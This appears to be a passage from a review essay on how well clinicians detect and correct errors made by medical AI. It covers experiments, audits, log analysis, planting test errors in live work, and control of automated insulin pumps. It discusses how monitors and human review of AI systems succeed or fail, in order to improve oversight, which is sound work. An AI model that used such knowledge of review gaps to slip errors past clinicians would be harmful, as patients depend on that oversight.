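In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so the best policy was to treat everyone. The 105 physicians treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56 per cent of the others. The average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer patients in the less sensitive group, which would mean about five fewer recoveries. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was 50 for both groups. They rated it 70 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others, so the label mainly led them to overrate the drug for the group supposed to benefit.

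In the second experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so it was useless. The 118 physicians gave it to 78 per cent of the highly sensitive group and 37 per cent of the less sensitive group. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating was 0 for both.

The physicians' own decisions limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, they left an average of only six or seven of their 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and had little to compare them with. This can't fully explain their ratings, because they had a fair comparison in the less sensitive group and still rated a useless drug at almost half of the maximum on average. In that group, the average physician treated 11 patients, of whom about 8 recovered, and left about 19 untreated,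 of whom about 13 recovered.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think the labels were experimental, and had learned in their careers to follow established classifications unless they had a strong reason not to. But this defends their decisions better than their ratings, because a doctor can reasonably follow a protocol while noticing that her patients recover just as often without the drug.

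In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how often they gave the drug. A hospital therefore probably couldn't use a survey about trust to identify the clinicians most likely to follow a wrong classification. It would do better to compare outcomes across many patients itself than to expect each clinician to do so from memory.

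### Errors in drafted text

When a system drafts text, a reviewer has to find errors inside sentences that mostly read well. Biro and co-workers (2025) tested this with replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area saw 18 messages with AI-generated drafts, 4 of which contained errors. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, a detection rate of 25 to 35 per cent.

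*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint on a more recent trial in a children's emergency department, where the patients were real and the software itself made the errors. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents prepared from either standard templates or a language model's draft, and analysed 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

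A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, unless many of the wrongly expanded abbreviations were repeats of the same one. A plausible explanation is that an unsupported statement contains something the doctor doesn't remember, whereas a wrong expansion matches something that is in the notes. For example, "MS" can stand for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or for multiple sclerosis. A doctor who remembers writing "MS" may not question either expansion.

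Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential, even though 16 of the 22 wrong expansions got through. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But a trial of this size could easily miss a rare, serious error, and Yesil notes that the trial did not measure long-term health after discharge.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians edited drafts for the same 50 cases. An audit found only one invention in the 50 drafts, where the model had recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This fits the results from the children's hospital, where doctors also caught most of the unsupported additions. But we can't tell from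 a single error how reliably physicians catch such inventions in general.

The same audit found six omissions in the drafts. When the physicians wrote their own notes on those cases, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items probably mattered little. Alternatively, people and the model may tend to miss the same things.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care ward

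*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that clinicians can stop unsafe advice. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that was presented as an AI system's but that the researchers had invented. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of at least one treatment.

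The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.5, so the doctors distinguished unsafe from safe advice much better than chance. The 29 per cent probably overstates their rate of false overrides, since experts don't agree on the best doses in sepsis. Even before they saw any advice, the doctors prescribed very different amounts for the same patient.

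According to the paper's abstract, 92 per cent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure includes doctors who didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, if one was available in time. The abstract compares the 92 per cent with a 29 per cent rejection rate for safe advice, which doesn't include requests for help.

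After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice they had wanted to stop. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70 per cent compared with 28 per cent). Access to a senior doctor may therefore matter as much for preventing unsafe treatment as junior doctors' ability to recognise every error themselves.

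Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors give some idea of how they recognised unsafe advice. They looked at the AI screen about 37 per cent more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the system's explanations or go back more often to the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may simply have noticed that the recommended dose was far from the one they had just chosen. This would work well for extreme doses but not for moderately wrong ones.

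Festor and colleagues also told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, whereas participants in the heart-sound experiment had heard that their software was 96 per cent accurate. This may be another reason the doctors did so much better, along with the size of the errors and the repeated question about stopping the advice. A 2026 neurocritical care preprint also tested how clinicians respond to deliberately harmful advice.

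### Good advice that clinicians reject

In many experiments, the advice is mostly right and helps clinicians more than it harms them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with software. They corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of these 46, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the software's, so wrong advice can explain at most 13 of them.

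The clinicians initially disagreed with the software in 499 cases and accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these. They were right in 96 per cent of the cases where they accepted it and 32 per cent of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors accepted the software's diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for residents, but they were wrong in 15 of their 26 rejections.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians often ignored correct advice. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans with and without software that looks for severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The software identified all 100 scans that showed the condition. The cardiologists missed 21 per cent of these cases without the software and still missed 16 per cent when they had its correct answer,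 a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of these misses involved a form of the disease in which the valve is narrow but the pressure difference across it is not high. The cardiologists needed the most help with this form, yet the share they detected rose only from 66 to 72 per cent. But they read faster, taking about 4.5 minutes per scan instead of 6.

The cardiologists had some reason to be sceptical, because the software also flagged 18 of the 50 scans that showed only moderate narrowing. Playford and colleagues developed the software themselves. It works from the same kind of measurements that define the disease, which may partly explain its perfect score on severe cases. They also report that accuracy improved significantly among four of the five cardiologists, but they excluded the fifth after seeing that the software had not helped, so this is weak evidence.

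### Clinicians with a system and the system alone

The software found every severe case, while cardiologists using it found 84 per cent, which raises the question of what the cardiologists added. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system* (2022) had reported a similar result. Software predicted the failure of transplanted kidneys with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Overall, doctors scored 0.81 on their own and slightly lower with access to the software.

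Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. Combinations did best when people alone were more accurate than the system, and lost accuracy when the system alone was more accurate. Vinas and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone, but that was true only under some conditions.

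Newer trials with language models show more benefit for doctors, but doctors using a model do not clearly outperform the model alone. Bokov and colleagues summarise three of these trials. In a trial by Goh and co-workers (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. In a second trial by the same group (2025), doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model. In the trial by Everett and co-workers, doctors with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone, whichever went first.

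The same can happen with drafted text. Song and colleagues had independent physicians rate handwritten discharge notes, unedited drafts and physician-edited drafts without knowing how each had been produced. On a scale from 1 to 5, the unedited drafts scored 4.45 for correctness, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The edited drafts were more concise but slightly less complete than the unedited ones. These differences are small, and the raters often disagreed about correctness. When the researchers used only each rater's first assessment of each case, the edited and unedited drafts differed only in conciseness.

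Yet five of the six physicians had removed the only fabrication in the drafts. A reviewer can therefore catch a potentially dangerous error without raising the notes' average quality, because one error in 50 drafts has little effect on the average.

Comparisons with the system alone also usually use a system that works as intended. In the heart-sound experiment, the software alone was more accurate than the participants in the first block but less accurate in every later block. A hospital that had removed its reviewers after the first block would have lost accuracy as soon as the software deteriorated. But the participants were poor at noticing the deterioration, so the experiment supports keeping a reviewer only until the hospital has a better way to detect malfunctions.

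In diagnostic trials, researchers also often write up the case in advance, so the model receives facts that a clinician would normally have to find by questioning and examining the patient. A model that beats doctors on written cases might do worse if it had to rely on what a confused patient says in an emergency department.

### What experiments leave out

Errors are much more common in most of these experiments than they probably are in practice. The advice was wrong for half of the heart sounds, a third of the simulated intensive care patients and 4 of the 18 message drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Chen and co-workers in which about 7 per cent of draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage,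 has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A clinician who catches 80 per cent of errors in an experiment may therefore catch a smaller share at work.

Participants also know they are being tested. The intensive care doctors had to say after every recommendation whether they would stop it. Doctors aren't asked this on an ordinary ward, so the question probably made them more vigilant than usual. But carelessness in an online experiment harms no real patient, so some participants may try less hard than they would at work.

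Clinicians may catch more wrong advice in practice than in these experiments, where they had less clinical information. The participants who judged heart sounds knew only the patient's age group and sex and the recording's location on the chest. Outside the experiment, a doctor who was unsure could examine the patient or order an ultrasound scan. The intensive care doctors made one decision per patient, whereas on a ward they could see how the patient responded and change the dose.

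The lack of pressure in these experiments probably makes clinicians look better at catching wrong advice than they are in practice. Participants could replay the heart sounds as often as they liked, and the intensive care doctors had no time limit. No other emergencies interrupted them, and they weren't at the end of a night shift.

Because these differences work in opposite directions, nobody can use an experiment's detection rate to calculate the rate on a particular ward. Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to hold elsewhere. Doctors in the children's emergency department caught far more unsupported additions than wrong abbreviations under the same conditions, so other hospitals have good reason to check whether their own doctors miss wrong abbreviations too.

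Many experiments also include only a few different errors. The 20 physicians who edited message drafts made 80 decisions about drafts with errors, but there were only four such drafts. Testing 200 physicians would give a more precise detection rate for those four drafts, but it wouldn't show whether physicians catch other kinds of error. To find that out, researchers would need to plant many different errors and show each physician only some of them.

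Most of these experiments are also too short to show how control changes with experience. The intensive care simulation took about an hour per doctor. Schlicker and colleagues, citing a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and co-workers (2025), warn that clinicians who use accurate software for months may come to trust it more and lose some of their own skill. But clinicians may also learn which errors the software tends to make. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by testing the same clinicians when they start using a system and again a year later.

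## What can hospital records and audits show?

A hospital's records come from real patients, ordinary workloads and clinicians who don't think anyone is testing them, so these records avoid several weaknesses of the experiments. But the logs from automated medical systems mainly show what the reviewer did. To learn how many errors the reviewer caught, the hospital also has to find out when the system was wrong, which usually requires an audit.

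### Reading the logs

Many systems log how often reviewers override them, the reasons reviewers give, how much of a draft reviewers change and how long each case takes. The results on any of these measures can have an innocent or a worrying explanation.

| What the log shows | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The system is usually right | Reviewers approve its outputs without looking |
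| Many overrides | The system often warns needlessly | Reviewers dismiss its outputs out of habit |
| Few words changed | The drafts are good | Reviewers skim them |
| Many words changed | Reviewers prefer their own style | The drafts are full of errors |
| Little time per case | The cases are simple | Nobody reads them |
| Much time per case | Reviewers read carefully | The window stays open while they do other work |
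| One reason for most overrides | The system keeps making the same mistake | Reviewers click the first option on the list |

In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of text-generating software in hospitals, Wang and Wang (2026) warn that a low edit rate is ambiguous if the hospital hasn't specified who reviews which output and when. The low rate may reflect good drafts, superficial review or automation bias.

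Logs are better at revealing change. If a radiologist who used to override 6 per cent of flags now overrides 1 per cent, and neither the software nor her patients have changed, the hospital has reason to re-read some of her recent cases. Log data is also available early. *Validation is not enough*, a study of how deployed systems deteriorate, notes that when hospitals use Epic's sepsis model, the logs record when staff acknowledge a warning and how soon they act, whereas it typically takes days to weeks to establish who had sepsis.

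### Overridden medication warnings

For decades, prescribing software has recorded when doctors override its warnings about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors commonly override most of these warnings. The override rate alone can't show whether frequent needless warnings have led doctors to dismiss all warnings, though this effect, called alert fatigue, is a common explanation.

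Suppose a hospital's software issues 10,000 warnings in a month and doctors override 9,000 of them. Pharmacists review a random 200 of the overrides and judge 180 justified, for example because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. They also review 100 of the 1,000 accepted warnings and find that all were right. Applied to the whole month, these results suggest that 8,100 warnings were needless and 1,900 were right. By this estimate, the doctors overrode all of the needless warnings but also 900 of the right ones, or 47 per cent. They were therefore good at recognising needless warnings but poor at heeding the others, which the 90 per cent override rate alone could not show.

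A warning can also work even if the doctor overrides it. A doctor may keep a risky combination because the patient needs both drugs, but order a blood test because of the warning. The log records only the override. Doctors also sometimes select "will monitor" to close the window and then forget to order the test. A hospital can check this by searching the patient's record for the test. "Will monitor" is therefore a more useful reason than "not clinically relevant", which nobody can check without judging the case again.

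Warning logs also leave out dangerous combinations that the software fails to recognise. To find these, the pharmacists would have to re-read a sample of prescriptions that triggered no warning.

### Editing and errors in an ambient-note pilot

Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the clinic note from it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered and used the scribe for 7,545 notes.

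The vendor supplied edit data for 960 of these notes. It counted the words that the physician had added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the length of the final note. The median was 9 per cent, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9 per cent) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent.

The physicians also checked 356 drafts from their own consultations for errors, usually on the same day. They found omissions in 18 per cent of the drafts and invented statements in 11.5 per cent. In 9.3 per cent, the software had misattributed or wrongly included material from the conversation. Four drafts contained or left out something that might lead to unfair treatment. About a third of the drafts had at least one problem that the physician considered more than negligible. In 19 drafts (5.3 per cent), the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if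 nobody corrected it. One of these errors was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the treatment plan.

Together, the two sets of figures are compatible with any error detection rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Physicians edited 85 per cent of the notes, and only about 32 per cent of the drafts had a problem, so they could have corrected every error. They could also have corrected none, if all their edits concerned style or passages that were already accurate.

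Taylor and colleagues don't report whether the errors in the 356 drafts remained in the signed notes. They also don't compare the ratings and edits for individual notes, although they plan to study how the two measures relate. Because the physician supplies both, a detection rate based on that comparison would cover only errors she had noticed. If she doesn't notice that a medication is missing, for example, she will neither report the omission in the survey nor add the medication to the note, so the omission will count neither as an error nor as a miss. Looking for errors to report may also have made her read more carefully than usual.

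The results for ear, nose and throat specialists suggest that the amount of editing reveals little about errors. These specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4 per cent of the words in the 21 of their notes that had edit data. Family doctors found errors in some of their drafts but changed a median of only 8.3 per cent of the words. The pilot included only three ear, nose and throat specialists, so one person's taste could explain much of the difference.

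To calculate a detection rate, the hospital would need the draft, the signed note and a recording or transcript of the consultation. Someone other than the physician would list the errors in the draft and check which remained in the signed note. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with transcripts. The recording may miss things the physician saw but didn't mention aloud, such as a rash, but it is the best available record of what people said.

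Deleting recordings of consultations protects patients' privacy but destroys evidence that auditors need. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of ambient scribes, notes that products differ in how long they keep recordings and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. A hospital could ask a random sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings for a few weeks, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

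O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This result may not apply to ambient scribes, because an omission doesn't look wrong on the page the way a misheard word often does. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on these scribes, adds that they can change the intent or emphasis of what someone said, which a clinician may also be unable to see from the text.

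### What clinicians change

In another Californian study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They grouped the changes into 713 edits and labelled each one by its content, allowing several labels per edit.

| Content of the edit | Share of edits |
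|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

Most of these edits concerned medical content and few were only about style, so stylistic preference is a less likely explanation for the heavy editing. The clinicians had evidently read at least the passages they changed. But an edit to medical content doesn't always correct an error. One example changes "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which replaces a nonsensical dose of an epilepsy drug. Another changes "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which makes a correct diagnosis more precise. A hospital that counted both as caught errors would overstate how often the software was wrong and how many errors its clinicians caught.

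The number of changed words is also a poor guide to an edit's importance. Replacing "due to" with "likely due to" adds one word but turns a firm conclusion into a tentative one. Inserting "It was a pleasure to see this patient" adds several words without affecting treatment.

Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and compared the final versions with the drafts rather than with the consultations. The study therefore can't show how many errors remained in these notes or in unedited ones.

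Clinicians can edit drafted replies to patients often and still miss errors, for example by improving a message's tone but overlooking wrong advice in it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. Yet in the experiment described earlier, most of the 20 physicians who edited such drafts failed to deal adequately with the errors.

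### Time and the insurance denials

Time logs are hard to interpret when software does some of the writing. Wang and Wang cite a study of discharge summaries in rehabilitation, where the median completion time fell from 23 minutes to 10. Researchers sampled 11 summaries for safety, and 9 contained at least one error that a therapist needed to check. The 13 minutes saved may have come from typing, checking or both. In a pilot of software-drafted replies to patients, support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3. The support staff may have answered simpler messages or read the drafts less carefully.

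A time log is much stronger evidence when the recorded time is too short for anyone to have done the review. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Consumer Action's summary of the report (2023), an algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying "We literally click and submit" and reports the doctor's estimate that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

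At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each patient's file would have taken 25,000 hours. A few careful reviews within the average, or unlogged time that a doctor spent reading before opening the batch, could not explain so large a difference. The company documents described by ProPublica also indicate that doctors could reject claims without opening the file.

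Cigna disputes the criticism. According to The Hospitalist, the company says it uses the technology to verify the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay physicians faster. If a denial depends only on whether two codes match, a doctor might add little by reading the file. The defence is weaker if Cigna denied the claims on medical grounds, because many American states require a company doctor to review such denials.

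An independent reviewer would have to re-read a random sample of the denied claims to find out how many of the denials were wrong. The time log doesn't show this, and neither do appeals, because few patients make them. PBS reported that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. Former Cigna employees said the company knew that many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing.

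Two Cigna members sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked a federal court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

Hospitals could use the same reasoning for their own systems. They could time clinicians reading carefully, set the minimum time a proper review could take, and count the approvals that were faster. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note. The minimum would have to be much lower, since some notes are short and need no changes. Many approvals below the minimum would indicate a problem, but a lack of them would not show that reviewers were paying attention.

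### Re-reading a random sample

An audit supplies what the logs lack, a separate judgement of whether the system was right. The most informative kind covers both accepted and overridden outputs:

1. The hospital draws a random sample of all the system's outputs from a chosen period.
2. For each output, it retrieves the original scan or recording, the output exactly as the reviewer saw it, and her final decision.
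3. An expert examines the original material without seeing the output or the decision.
4. Someone else compares the expert's verdict with both and sorts the outputs into correct acceptances, false overrides, caught errors and missed errors.
5. If the expert disagrees with the reviewer, another expert settles the question without knowing whose verdict is whose.

Blinding matters because an expert who sees the software's answer, as the auditors at Medica did, is subject to the same influence as the reviewer. Even a blinded expert can miss the same bleed as the reviewer, and because they agree, nobody looks again. A hospital can reduce this risk by having two experts read at least part of the sample.

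The main drawback of random audits is their cost, especially when errors are rare. Wang and Wang recommend combining them with audits targeted at risky cases. Risky cases could include notes signed within seconds or scans on which the software was uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes a tool that assesses the uncertainty of software for detecting brain bleeds. Targeted audits find more errors per hour of work, but they can't replace the random sample because the detection rate among risky cases may differ from the rate among all cases.

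A cheaper audit covers only the outputs that the reviewer accepted. It shows how many errors she missed, and therefore how many could affect patients, but not how many she caught. Suppose two departments each process 1,000 outputs. In one, the software makes 10 errors and the reviewers catch none. In the other, it makes 50 errors and the reviewers catch 40. About 1 per cent of accepted outputs are wrong in both departments, so the audit would not distinguish the reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors from those who catch none.

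Adding a sample of overrides to the audit would reveal the difference. An audit of acceptances alone can still help find the kinds of error that reviewers overlook. If most of the errors left in signed notes are omitted medications, the hospital could ask physicians to compare each draft with the patient's medication list.

### Planting errors in live work

A hospital can also plant errors instead of searching for real ones. To test physicians who use an ambient scribe, the hospital would compile a list of realistic errors, such as a wrong dose of the diabetes drug metformin. The software would insert one error into each of a small, random share of drafts and save a copy of the original text. When the physician signed such a draft, a message would reveal the planted error before the note entered the record. The software would log whether she had corrected it and restore the original text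 if she hadn't.

The share of planted errors a physician corrects is her detection rate for errors of that kind. It measures her performance on an ordinary day, which neither an experiment nor a survey can do. But it applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. Omissions are harder to plant well, because a physician may choose not to restore a deleted detail she considers unimportant.

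Airport security has long used a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and a message later shows the screener whether she caught or missed the artificial threat. These artificial threats measure her detection rate and keep her from working for months without seeing a target.

When an airport tests its screeners with artificial images, the worst result of a mistake is that staff search a harmless bag. In a hospital, an artificial bleed left on a patient's head scan might lead a stroke team to withhold a clot-dissolving drug that the patient needed. A safer test would add a complete old scan to the radiologist's list under a fictitious name. The hospital could choose a scan with a confirmed bleed that the software had failed to flag, to find out whether the radiologist looks for bleeds on unflagged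 scans.

Breast screening programmes avoid the danger by testing readers outside live work. In Britain, a scheme called PERFORMS gives readers sets of mammograms with known outcomes. Everyone reads the same cases, which makes results easy to compare, and no patient is waiting for an answer. But readers know they are being tested, and the sets contain a much larger share of cancers than ordinary screening does. A good result shows that a reader can find cancers, but it doesn't show that she looks as carefully when she is busy with ordinary screening. To test human control of software, the sets would also need to include the software's outputs, some of them wrong.

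### Is it ethical to plant errors?

The most serious objection to planting errors in live work is that one of them might reach a patient. Even if none does, a radiologist who spends ten minutes on a fictitious scan makes real patients wait. Planted errors also deceive staff, who may resent it, particularly if managers use the results to punish them. And clinicians who know about the tests might dismiss a real error as another planted one.

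A hospital can reduce these risks by telling staff that some outputs contain planted errors, without saying which, and by seeking approval from staff, patient representatives and an ethics committee. It could also exclude emergencies and test the mechanism that intercepts planted errors before using it on real work. To discourage people from dismissing real errors as tests, it could require them to correct or report everything suspicious in the same way. It could use individual results only for training, although this would be hard to defend if a reviewer repeatedly missed dangerous errors.

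It should also decide in advance when to stop. Wang and Wang propose stopping if, for instance, a serious error goes uncorrected or someone bypasses human review, however large the average benefit. For planted errors, a sensible rule would be to suspend the programme if even one enters a patient's record.

A hospital also takes a risk if it doesn't measure how many of the software's errors its clinicians catch. Patients are already exposed to those errors, and without a measurement the hospital can't tell whether that exposure is acceptable. Planting a few errors that the hospital can intercept may be justified if it shows that clinicians miss many real ones.

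Planted errors are unnecessary where real ones are common. In the Davis pilot, planting an error in one of every 200 notes would have produced about 38 errors, little more than one per physician. If the 5.3 per cent rate of potentially serious errors applied to all 7,545 drafts, the software itself produced about 400 such errors. Comparing a few hundred drafts with the recordings and signed notes would have measured how often physicians caught errors, without deceiving them. The case for planting errors is stronger when the software makes very few.

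### How often does anyone check?

Published studies rarely describe such checks. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. This does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", because a project may have had such a mechanism without reporting it. The review also seems to concern clinicians' feedback on the software's performance, so clinicians may still have been reviewing individual outputs.

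Hospitals more often monitor the software. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1 per cent of American hospitals did some monitoring after implementation in 2024. But a hospital can track its software's accuracy without learning whether its clinicians catch the errors. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which used two deployments to develop a checklist for Britain's National Health Service, found that plans for monitoring and stopping the systems were among the less complete preparations at launch, and that staff had no clear way to escalate disagreements between a clinician and the software.

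Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 11 focused on implementation. Many of the others compared clinicians with and without software, which doesn't by itself show whether clinicians reject the software's errors. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 asked people how much they trusted the system, 17 observed what they did, and only 6 examined whether their trust matched the system's accuracy. Many studies discussed accountability and patient safety, but few made them part of the main evaluation.

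Strong and colleagues recommend measuring stated trust together with actual behaviour and how well reliance matches correctness, under different error rates and time pressures. Hospitals may be doing more of this than the literature suggests, since they have little reason to publish routine audits and some reason to keep embarrassing ones private. A hospital that has done such an audit could support its claim of control by releasing the detection rate, the number of errors used to calculate it and how it chose the sample.

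## How can control be checked when no one reviews each decision?

When an automated medical system acts without case-by-case review, people control it by limiting what it may do, watching for signs of trouble, taking over when it fails and switching it off. A hospital can test this control by causing a fault on purpose and measuring what happens next. It can't judge the control by counting overrides, because nobody sees most of the individual outputs.

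| Part of control | What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Share of cases outside the limits that the system handles anyway | Submit invented cases that it should refuse |
| Watching one patient | Time from fault to alarm, and from alarm to response | Cause a fault on a test device and read the alarm logs |
| Watching many patients | Delay before someone notices a drop in performance | Re-check a regular sample of results |
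| Taking over | Share of takeovers that leave the patient safe | Stage failures in a simulator |
| Switching off | Time until the system stops, and what the patient then goes without | Stop it during a drill |
| Doing nothing | What the system does if nobody responds | Leave an alarm unanswered on a test device |

Response times measured in drills mean little unless they are compared with how long the patient can safely wait. A fifteen-minute response is too late for a patient who can wait only ten minutes. People also tend to respond faster in drills than in routine work, because they know they should be paying attention.

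### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). An automated insulin delivery system has three parts: a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm that predicts how glucose will change, and a pump that delivers insulin through a thin tube. The system adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, even while the user sleeps. The user must still estimate the carbohydrates in each meal and request a dose.

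Gaube and colleagues use this example to try out their oversight template, a form for recording who monitors a system, what they can see and how they can intervene. Their entries show that control is divided between people who work at very different speeds.

| Who | What they see | What they can change | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, parent or school nurse | Glucose trend, alarms, physical symptoms | Doses, temporary targets, whether automation is on | Minutes |
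| Clinic | Past data, such as time spent with low glucose | The basic treatment settings | Every three months, or after an incident |
| Manufacturer | Logs and incident reports from many users | The software | When it releases an update |

The patient is both the person at risk and the main overseer. Very low glucose can cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness, so too much insulin can disable the one person who could stop the pump. She loses what Sterz and colleagues call self-control just when she needs it. The system's behavior when nobody responds is therefore especially important. If it predicts low glucose, it should reduce or suspend insulin without waiting for her. A manufacturer can check this in a simulator by leaving every alarm unanswered for a whole night.

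Another weakness is that the alarms depend on the same sensor as the algorithm. If the sensor reads normal while her glucose is dangerously low, the pump keeps delivering insulin and the low-glucose alarm stays silent. She might notice shaking or sweating, unless she is asleep. The template also lists the risk that automation makes users less vigilant or masks their symptoms. A fingerstick test, which measures glucose in a drop of blood, doesn't depend on the sensor, but she won't do one unless she suspects a problem.

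### A blocked tube at night

The template mentions blocked pumps as a fault that users may not notice. In an invented example, a woman's pump tube becomes blocked while she sleeps.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:00 | The tube blocks, and insulin stops reaching her body |
| 01:00 | Her glucose is rising, so the algorithm orders more insulin, which doesn't arrive |
| 02:30 | The high-glucose alarm sounds |
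| 02:50 | The alarm, which has been getting louder, wakes her |
| 03:00 | A fingerstick test confirms the reading, and she injects insulin with a pen and replaces the tube |
| 04:30 | Her glucose is falling |

The blockage had lasted three and a half hours when the alarm sounded. She responded 20 minutes later and treated herself 10 minutes after that. A clinic that looked only at her response times would wrongly conclude that control worked well, because those times leave out most of the delay. Training her to wake faster could save a few minutes at most, while a pump that detected the blockage sooner could save hours. The delay matters because a person without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within hours.

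To take over successfully, she had to wake up, doubt her screen, and deliver insulin by another route. The screen displays "insulin on board", an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active, and the estimate may include doses that never reached her. She could have concluded that plenty of insulin was working and gone back to sleep, or requested another dose from the blocked pump.

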